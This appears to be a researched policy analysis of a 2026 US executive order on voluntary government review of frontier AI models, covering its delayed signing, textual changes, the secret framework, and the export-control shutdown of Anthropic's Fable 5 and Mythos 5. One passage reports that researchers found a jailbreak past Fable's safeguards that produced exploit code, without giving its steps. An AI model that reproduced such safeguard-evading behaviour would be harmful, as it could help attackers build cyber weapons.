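### Regulation, absent executives and the 90 days

One source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". The source called the order unnecessary and "something doomers wanted", so they probably agreed with Sacks. Trump's record makes the claim believable, and Axios also reported in June that he had not been keen on the order. But dislike of regulation doesn't explain why he came within hours of signing the draft, or why he signed most of the same text in June.

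Four people told Politico that attendance was also part of the reason for the delay. The White House had sent invitations only a day before the event, many of the executives lived in California, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all expected to send someone more junior than their chief executives. Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also said that several chief executives could not come. A poor turnout could have made it easier to postpone the event, but a new date would have solved that problem, and Trump said he objected to the order itself.

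The length of the review is a better explanation. Companies had asked for 14 days instead of 90, and Sacks had wanted a shorter period even when he seemed content with the rest. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Trump dropped the May version after Sacks and AI companies warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. On the day of the June signing, Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a victory, but he is one of the few people to have discussed the objection under his own name.

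Most of these explanations are compatible. Trump dislikes regulation, and he could easily have changed his mind when an adviser he trusted told him, on the morning of a poorly attended ceremony, that a 90-day review would help China. The sources conflict only about when Musk and Zuckerberg called and whether Sacks "hated" the order, as Axios's source said, or could live with it.

### Who wanted Trump to sign?

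OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government" and put safe deployment first. His on-the-record remarks supported cooperation but did not endorse the draft's exact terms.

There is less evidence from May about Anthropic's position. Kahn reported that the company favoured the voluntary system, but did not quote anyone from it. After the June signing, Anthropic publicly called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

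A company could support the order and still object to the 90-day period. Several AI executives said their companies might not be ready to share models that far ahead, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. But after the cancellation, executives at several of the largest companies told officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever.

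Even some critics of regulation were comfortable with the plan. Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, called it "a pretty moderate approach" and said it was nothing like FDA-style licensing. Two days before the planned signing, Vice President Vance told reporters that the administration had found "the right balance" between safety and innovation.

Treasury Secretary Bessent was one of the order's strongest supporters inside the government, mainly because he feared what models like Mythos could do to banks. In April he said publicly that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others and that he wanted to bring them together to share good practice (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He also had a diplomatic reason to want the matter settled. WIRED reported that he planned to explore a similar framework with China, but the talks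 had to wait until the administration agreed on its domestic policy.

### The factions in the White House

Politico's sources described three camps among senior officials. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* and TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) summarise Politico's report.

| Camp | Main figures | What they wanted |
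|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Sacks | Fast development, to stay ahead of China |
| Voluntary review | Wiles, the chief of staff; Bessent | An early look at new models, with companies free to refuse |
| Tighter restrictions | Defense Secretary Hegseth; his deputy, Michael | Stronger controls to keep rivals such as China from exploiting the models |

Wiles and Bessent clearly wanted an order, though they were in the middle on how much to ask of companies. One official said Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". The Daily Beast misleadingly describes the pair as "on the fence". According to WIRED, Wiles took charge of reviving the order, with Bessent and Cairncross.

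People in the same office also took different sides. Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, had compared AI review to drug approval, while his deputy Baasch was Sacks's main ally inside the White House. Vance defended the administration's approach in public, but Semafor's sources said some of his staff sympathised with the industry's objections. A White House spokesperson said the president's team was "united".

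The way officials wrote the order probably made late opposition more likely. ONCD began working with the large AI companies at the end of April, and its lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements before meetings. A source told Politico that the order never went through the usual process in which departments comment on a draft. But Kahn wrote that officials from several departments had negotiated the wording for weeks. Both accounts can be true, because officials can negotiate informally without giving every department a formal chance to object. An opponent who had missed that chance, or who worked outside the government as Sacks did, could still go straight to Trump.

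### Would a voluntary review have cost the US its lead?

A 90-day review could have delayed an American model without ending the country's lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 June, and a Chinese company will release an equally good one on 1 December. If the American company waits 90 days for the review, it launches on 30 August and has three months without Chinese competition instead of six. Its researchers are still six months ahead, because they can keep working on the next model during the review. But the company loses sales, which over time could leave it with less money for research.

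Now suppose a second American company has an equally good model and declines the review, as the draft allowed. It launches the model on 1 June, so customers can still buy an American model six months before the Chinese one. The company that accepted the review loses business, but mostly to its American rival.

Sacks's argument therefore works only if nearly all the leading American companies take part. They might have, since a senior official told Politico that all the companies had promised to go along with the voluntary review. In that case, no American rival would have launched early, and the delay would have affected the whole industry.

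But the delay might have been short. The Daily Record reported that, the day before the planned signing, companies were expected to commit to giving the government about two weeks, not 90 days. In the example, a two-week delay would cut the American company's head start from six months to about five and a half. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea", but that a slow process could have a very large downside.

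Some officials who supported the order also cited China, saying that without a review, it would be able to use new American models to attack the United States. A few weeks of early access could have given defenders time to fix some of the flaws those models found. Trump did not mention this risk in his public explanation.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that companies that take part launch later than those that don't, but they argue that having no order would slow the industry too. Without one, large businesses and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use new models if they are unsure of the risks, and the government would keep arranging access privately, case by case. They also warn that a White House without a plan could rush into much harsher rules after a serious AI-enabled attack.

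Officials were already improvising in May. Kahn reported that after blocking wider access to Mythos, the White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's similar GPT-5.5. Companies cannot easily plan a launch when they do not know how officials will treat it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein do not estimate how much this uncertainty slows adoption, so it is impossible to say whether the uncertainty would do more harm than a review. The draft would also have removed only part of the uncertainty, because companies might still not have known in time whether a model was covered.

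## How much of the draft survived in the order signed in June?

Nearly all of the draft survived in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order assigns the same tasks to the same officials and allows the same number of days for each. It cuts the government's maximum access to an unreleased model from 90 days to 30, and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of people to consult. The other changes are editorial. Agencies have since issued a directive on patching, opened the clearinghouse and finished the voluntary framework, which the White House refuses to publish.

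### How did officials revive the order?

Work on the order resumed within days of the cancelled ceremony, and may never have stopped. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government index of documents about the framework. The index lists a seven-page draft order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after the cancellation. According to the index, the draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authority. The government has not released this version, so outsiders can't tell whether it still allowed 90 days. It may be the leaked text with only lawyers' comments added.

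WIRED credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the order. Officials worked through the last weekend of May to prepare for a White House meeting on Monday 1 June. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined remotely. Trump concluded that enough companies would accept a 30-day period, and approved the order that night. This left little time for rewriting, as aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning and Pompilio had posted an article about the signed order by 12:48 that afternoon. Trump signed in private this time, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

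### What changed in the text?

The table lists the differences between the transcript Gizmodo published in May and the White House text in the Federal Register, apart from capital letters, punctuation and layout.

| Place | Draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | "executive departments, agencies, and components" | "executive departments and agencies (agencies), and components" |
| 2(c)(iii) | Tools for "Federal agencies" | Tools for "agencies" |
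| 2(f) | "U.S. Tech Force" | "United States Tech Force" |
| Section 3, opening | Consult the director of NIST | Consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST |
| Section 3, opening | "other executive departments and agencies" | "other agencies" |
| 3(b)(i) | "U.S. Government" | "Federal Government" |
| 3(b)(ii) | Access for up to 90 days | Access for up to 30 days |
| 3(b), third item | Numbered (ii), like the item before it | Numbered (iii) |
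| 5(a)(ii) | "Director of OMB" | "Director of the Office of Management and Budget" |
| 5(d) | "costs of publication" | "costs for publication" |
| Date | "May XX, 2026" | "June 2, 2026" |

The clauses on the clearinghouse, the classified tests, licensing and criminal prosecution are word for word the same in the draft and the signed order. Some of the small edits are connected, because Section 1 of the signed order introduces "agencies" as a short form that later clauses can use alone. The other small edits look like careful copyediting.

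### How much did the two real changes matter?

Both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so the shorter period mainly limits what officials can ask for. A company that feared being pressed for the full period now faces a maximum that is 60 days shorter. The NSA and the other agencies also have 60 fewer days to test a model and repair their own systems.

No published account explains the change involving the Commerce Secretary. The draft listed the NSA and CISA directors with their department heads but listed the NIST director alone, so the new wording may only make the list consistent. It may also reflect the dispute between the Commerce Department and the security agencies over testing.

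In either case the department gained little, because the NSA director still does not have to consult it about which models are covered.

### "Scaled back" or "nearly identical"?

Pompilio's description of the signed order as "nearly identical" to the draft is better than "scaled back," the description used by Politico, CyberScoop, WIRED and BGR. Only the length of the review was scaled back, and WIRED itself reported few other substantive changes.

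Some descriptions of the changes were wrong. The Next Web called the signed order "substantially narrower" and wrote that the draft would have given the government "formal evaluation authority over frontier models". Both texts define the NSA director's role in the same words, and neither adds any power to stop a model's release.

The Washington Times (2026) wrongly presented the clause against mandatory licensing as a difference between the signed order and the draft, and wrongly described the expansion of Tech Force hiring as the "one new element". The draft already contained both, in clauses 3(c) and 2(f) respectively, and Gizmodo had quoted the licensing clause at the top of its May article.

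The licensing clause is also narrower than many reports suggest. It prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence but does not limit the government's powers under other laws.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the 30-day period a "minor win" for the technology industry and its advocates, but suggested that Sacks had won the battle over delay and "lost the war". The government would still decide what counted as a covered model and help choose the early customers, and a later administration could still try to make the system compulsory.

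Cooksey is right about the text, but whether Sacks lost depends on what he wanted. If he wanted no order, he failed. But he had reportedly been willing to accept an order with a shorter review, and the June order has one. His other warnings changed nothing; for instance, the signed order still does not exempt minor updates to existing models.

Other critics attacked features that the two versions share. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the signed order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". The draft was just as voluntary and gave the NSA just as much to do.

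### How did the deadlines move?

The postponement delayed every deadline by twelve days. If Trump had signed the order on 21 May, the 30-day tasks would have been due on 20 June and the 60-day tasks on 20 July. Because he signed it in June, they were due on 2 July and 1 August.

| Task | Due if signed on 21 May | Due under the signed order | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directives and guidance | 20 June | 2 July | A patching directive, issued 10 June |
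| Clearinghouse | 20 June | 2 July | Gold Eagle, announced 14 July |
| Classified tests and voluntary framework | 20 July | 1 August | A framework dated 31 July, not published |

### The patching directive

Under CISA's directive, a civilian agency has three days to repair a flaw, and must check whether an intruder has already used it, if four conditions are met:

- the affected system is exposed to the internet;
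- attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw;
- they can automate the attack;
- the attack gives them full control of the system.

Less dangerous flaws can wait longer. At one large agency that CISA studied, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

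Three days is fast by current standards. A Verizon report cited by CISA officials found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the directive does not deal with flaws that have no patch yet. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to judge the results.

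The order probably contributed little to this directive. CISA said the directive reflected the order's priorities, but also describes it as a way to combine and improve two older directives. One CISA official told reporters that the agency had already discussed the new time limits with a few other agencies.

The directive also covers only the first of the three things clause 2(c) asks for, faster defence of civilian federal systems. It does not expand AI-enabled defensive tools or help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain them. At the end of July, K&L Gates still expected more directives under the order, but none appears to have followed.

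### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. The Treasury may still have met the deadline, because the announcement said Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of flaws. The White House also promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures for flaws received or patched.

The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, as the draft had proposed. A senior official said Gold Eagle would use closed AI models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The draft had not specified whose models the clearinghouse would use, or whether it would run any itself.

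Less of the system is new than the announcement implied. K&L Gates explains that the reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University dates from 2020 and that only the part that collects and sorts the AI tools' reports is new, though CyberScoop's article describes the platform itself as new. The platform's age is good news for companies that report flaws, because the people who contact software makers and arrange repairs have done it for years.

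The arrangement raises a legal question because the university's institute is a research centre sponsored by the Department of War, and such centres may work for other departments only under limited conditions. K&L Gates advises companies to watch how the Treasury instructs the institute.

By 29 July the administration had not explained how a company could join or what would happen to its data, so a small utility deciding whether to report a flaw would have had no official guidance on either point. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed a Freedom of Information Act request for any terms of participation that officials had given to AI companies. The government's index of 30 October lists no such record. Officials may never have written any terms down, or the agencies' search may have missed them.

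### What is known about the framework?

The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to the government's index. It is dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. Companies travelled to Washington the next day to go through what Forlini (2026) called the "current draft", so the framework may not have been completely final.

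*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the threshold for covered models were classified, and that the White House kept the framework itself private even though it was unclassified. The order expressly requires secrecy only for the testing process.

People who knew the contents shared some of them with reporters. According to Nolan's article in Fortune (2026), a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms.

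If that account is accurate, the framework goes beyond the order's phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" and requires a model to be both dangerous and among the most capable. Mythos could therefore no longer be covered once better models appear. "National security risk" could also include dangers other than hacking, while the order addresses only hacking.

The framework excludes open models, but that may change. Two days after it was declared final, the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending it to open models.

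### Officials were already choosing partners

The index also shows that part of the scheme was running before the framework existed. It lists 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The records date from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework, to 17 September.

The government said it took the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. This suggests that developers proposed their own customers, that officials approved some or all of them, and that ONCD had a larger role than the order gives it. The index does not name the model or the partners.

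Outsiders cannot check how officials made these choices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, and that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for partners, and wants independent research centres with secure facilities to check the government's assessments.

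The federation accepts that an extra round of assessment would take time. The extra round would have fitted more easily into the draft's 90 days than into 30 days.

### The fight over publication

The Daily Signal reported that officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and said the document was still evolving. Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Stan described a coalition from both left and right that was pressing for publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that public discussion would help the country stay ahead of China. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text.

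Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration set up the review "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". That is probably too strong for a purely voluntary scheme, since officials need little special authority to accept what a company offers. The objection would be more serious if companies could not really refuse.

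The government first handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework's text and legal basis. But on 30 October ONCD replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

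Two of the government's reasons fit poorly with what officials had told reporters in August. One exemption it claimed for the framework applies only to properly classified information, but Constantin had reported that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong. Another protects, among other things, internal discussion that comes before a decision, but the White House had called the framework final and shown it to companies.

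The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies when they share threat information. For the question about legal authority, it pointed to the draft order of 24 May, which it also withheld. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November, and no ruling or release appears to have followed by early December.

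## Could the voluntary review have become compulsory in practice?

The review could have become compulsory in practice, because the draft's clause against licensing covered only the powers it created. Officials could still use all their other means of putting pressure on companies. The signed order contains the same clause, yet within a month of the June signing, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. They used export controls and informal requests, before the voluntary framework existed.

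### Sacks's argument, step by step

According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. The argument has four steps, and the draft could have done little about any of them.

| Step | Could the draft have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Agencies build a review | No. It ordered them to build one within 60 days |
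| Companies come to be expected to take part | No. It set no limit on how officials could encourage them |
| Refusing becomes costly | Only in part. It created no penalty, but left officials free to use other powers |
| A later government requires the review | No. A later president could replace the order, though compulsion would need its own legal basis |

Something similar has happened in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately before publishing it. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), this practice began as voluntary cooperation and "gained teeth" only when buyers, insurers and auditors started to expect it.

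The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a registration process in China grew into a licensing regime, and warns that an American government able to hold up a company's revenue could likewise extract concessions. But according to SecureWorld, China already required companies to file their generative AI services with a regulator in 2023. So the example seems to show a compulsory rule becoming stricter, which is not quite what Sacks predicted.

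The draft would also have made a compulsory system easier to build. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the signed order "builds the scaffolding" for one, because a government that wants to license dangerous models first needs a way to measure the danger. The center considers this a strength of the order, though Sacks would presumably have objected to it. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign, conceded that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one.

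### What would section 3(c) have stopped?

The clause says that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for new AI models. If the NSA had told a developer that section 3 required it to wait for approval, the developer could have pointed to the clause and refused.

The clause would have been no help in these cases:

- The Commerce Department restricts a model under export-control law. Section 3(c) covers only "this section", and section 5(a) of the text in Gizmodo leaves intact any authority that a law gives to an agency.
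- The Pentagon decides to buy only models that have been through the review. The developer can still release its model to everyone else, so this is not a licence.
- An official telephones a chief executive and asks for a two-week delay. The company is free to say no, at least formally.
- The next president signs an order that replaces this one.

The clause declines to authorise a new licensing regime but does not forbid one. Sacks overstated this when he wrote, in the June post that NewsBusters reproduces, that the signed order "expressly forbids" such a regime. The law firm Linklaters accepts that the clause is legally effective but warns that the review may not stay voluntary, because a president can revise or repeal an executive order at any time.

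Section 5(c), which gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, would have further weakened section 3(c). A company that believed an agency had violated section 3(c) by setting up a licensing system could not have sued on that ground. It would have had to show that the agency lacked statutory authority or had broken some other law.

Government contracts were the easiest way to pressure companies into taking part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the signed order does not specify what happens to companies that stay out, which leaves agencies room to reward those that join. The law firm adds that voluntary standards may later become requirements for contractors. Linklaters lists a better position for future government contracts among the advantages of taking part. Neither the draft nor the signed order mentions this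 advantage, so this is a prediction. But companies act on their lawyers' predictions, and such advice could make participation the norm without any official asking for it.

### What legal authority would compulsion have needed?

Some observers thought voluntary review was the most Trump could order by himself. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, told SecureWorld that it was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He saw no obvious basis in existing national security laws for making companies submit their models.

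Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also argues that the administration would have needed statutory authority to create a licensing system, either from an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or from a new one passed by Congress. The essay predicts that courts would quickly have blocked a system without that authority. The draft cites no specific statute, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States."

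President Biden's 2023 order imposed a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, without needing a new law. So if "review" includes reporting, Hogue-Spears understates what an executive order can require. But the order is a poor precedent for compulsory access or approval, because it required neither. It was also easy to undo, and Trump revoked it after fifteen months.

The answer therefore depends on what the government wants to compel.

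| What the government compels | Possible legal basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of test results | Defense Production Act | Biden's order of 2023 |
| Delivery of a model before release | No obvious statute | None |
| Approval before any release in the United States | Probably a new law | None |
| Approval before foreigners may use a model | Export-control law, though lawyers dispute this | Anthropic, June 2026 |
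| Review as a condition of selling to the government | The government's choices as a buyer | An option some officials favoured in early May |

### Would no order have been worse?

Frazier and Rozenshtein answered Sacks a week before the signing. They argued that officials were already involved in AI releases and would remain so without the order, through private, case-by-case deals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless."

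Sacks assumes that without a voluntary review, the government would leave a company alone. By May that was no longer true of the strongest models, since the White House had already blocked wider access to Mythos without needing an executive order.

Their argument has a weakness too. Rules protect a company only if it can read them and hold officials to them. The draft kept its test secret and gave companies no right to sue, so it offered them little protection. Ball himself opposed the order, so he evidently did not think it would fix the lawlessness he described.

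### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

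The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. Sacks had warned Trump about licensing in May, but now, from outside the government, he defended its power to take a model off the market. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his account of the administration's side. He said that the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyber weapon, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

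Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, though it had an interest in reaching that result. It also said that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

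The episode does not fit Sacks's prediction exactly, because Anthropic had not refused a voluntary review. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this early access did not protect the company. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw a model already on sale. The episode does show that refusing an informal request can seriously harm a company, which is the third step of the argument.

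The government's terms for lifting the controls fit the prediction better. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day, 19 days after losing it. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

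Anthropic also publicly committed to expand the government's early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, provide staff to work alongside the government's testers, and participate in the Treasury's clearinghouse. It had shared models before and might have made these commitments anyway. But although the order had described cooperation as voluntary, Anthropic now risked losing the right to offer its current models to foreigners if it didn't cooperate on future ones.

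### Was the export order legal?

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

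Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter applied to all foreign nationals, although it cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Suppose an engineer in Paris sends Fable a question. The answer goes to France, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the engineer never sees them. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not the same as receiving it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which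 suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government has two possible replies. First, a foreign company could ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might give away part of the technology. Second, Rozenshtein adds, some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. The letter did not rely on this second argument, since it targeted the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment is more convincing, partly because its author could read the letter, which appeared a day after Rozenshtein wrote.

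Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. According to War on the Rocks, it argued that no law the government could plausibly cite authorized the directive. Published accounts of the suit describe arguments about statutes and do not mention the order's licensing clause, which Legion could not have relied on in court because of section 5(c). The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

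### The request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

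OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Companies alone decide when to release a model, the official said, and the June order bars mandatory licensing. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model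 to the public on 9 July.

The official was right about the law, since nobody has identified a rule that OpenAI would have broken by launching on 26 June. But the company may not have felt free to launch, because it had watched the government shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown, and that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, though a company that hopes for quick approval has good reason to describe it that way.

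OpenAI had planned a full public launch for 26 June, so the delay was only 13 days, about as long as the review period some companies had wanted in May. The larger problem was that OpenAI could not plan for the delay, because it learned late how strict the limits would be and there was no published standard for lifting them.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, says the voluntary arrangement is compulsory in practice. He calls it a "new de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of his October article for Lawfare, and lists many questions about it that the unpublished framework leaves open. In a fuller argument for the Center for American Progress, he writes that the government now sets the standards that models must meet and influences who gets them early and when the public can have them. No single step creates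 a licensing system, he says, "but together they amount to one". He says the export controls on Anthropic threaten every other company, so a company that agrees to a request has not really volunteered.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president with unchecked power could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

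People with quite different politics describe the situation in similar terms. Ball told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. The law firm Spencer Fane concluded that the criminal penalties for violating export controls had made the voluntary framework "coercive in practice".

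Conner has limited evidence that a system existed. His case rests mainly on two episodes, one in which the government acted against a model after its release and another in which it asked for a delay and the company agreed. He quotes the Axios report of a "green light" as proof that government approval had become formal practice, but does not mention the White House's denial. He also treats it as certain that the action against Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which is likely but unproven.

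A real licensing system would also tell companies how to get a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which is closer to what happened than "licensing". In one respect this is worse for companies, because an applicant for a licence at least knows what to submit. The framework could have changed this in August, but the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for published criteria in October.

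### Did the voluntary framework cause this?

The voluntary review mostly did not become compulsory in practice. In June the framework had not been written, the NSA's test was not due until August, and no model could yet have been officially "covered". Even if Trump had signed the draft on 21 May, agencies would have had until 20 July to finish the framework and the test, and both episodes were over by then.

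Most of the officials involved were also not the ones the draft had put in charge. Lutnick's Commerce Department restricted Anthropic and tested GPT-5.6, although the draft had given it only a consulting role through NIST. The power used against Anthropic comes from a 2018 law, so the administration could have used it even if Trump had never signed an order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* wrote that the administration "reached past that executive order" to use it.

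The Foundation for American Innovation post argues that the order created involuntary licensing while claiming to set up voluntary testing, and that the events of June confirmed this. The timing counts against this argument, because officials were already limiting access to Mythos in the spring, and Ball dates the informal regime to that model, not to the order.

The signed order probably did affect the OpenAI case. GPT-5.6 went through roughly the stages the order describes. The government previewed the model for about a month, then approved partners got access, and then the public did. OpenAI said it accepted the limits while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases". The government's list of documents about trusted partners begins on 25 June, the day before the limited launch, though it does not name the model. Officials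 might have asked for a delay without the order, but with it they could ask for a specific sequence, and OpenAI had a reason to treat the request as temporary.

Sacks was therefore right that a voluntary review could become hard to refuse, but stopping the order would not have removed the pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein were right that officials would keep making private deals. They hoped an order would end these deals, but the deals continued in the weeks after Trump signed one. Neither side's argument has been fully tested, because that would require a company to decline the finished framework and release a covered model anyway, and none of the reporting on these two episodes describes a company that has tried.
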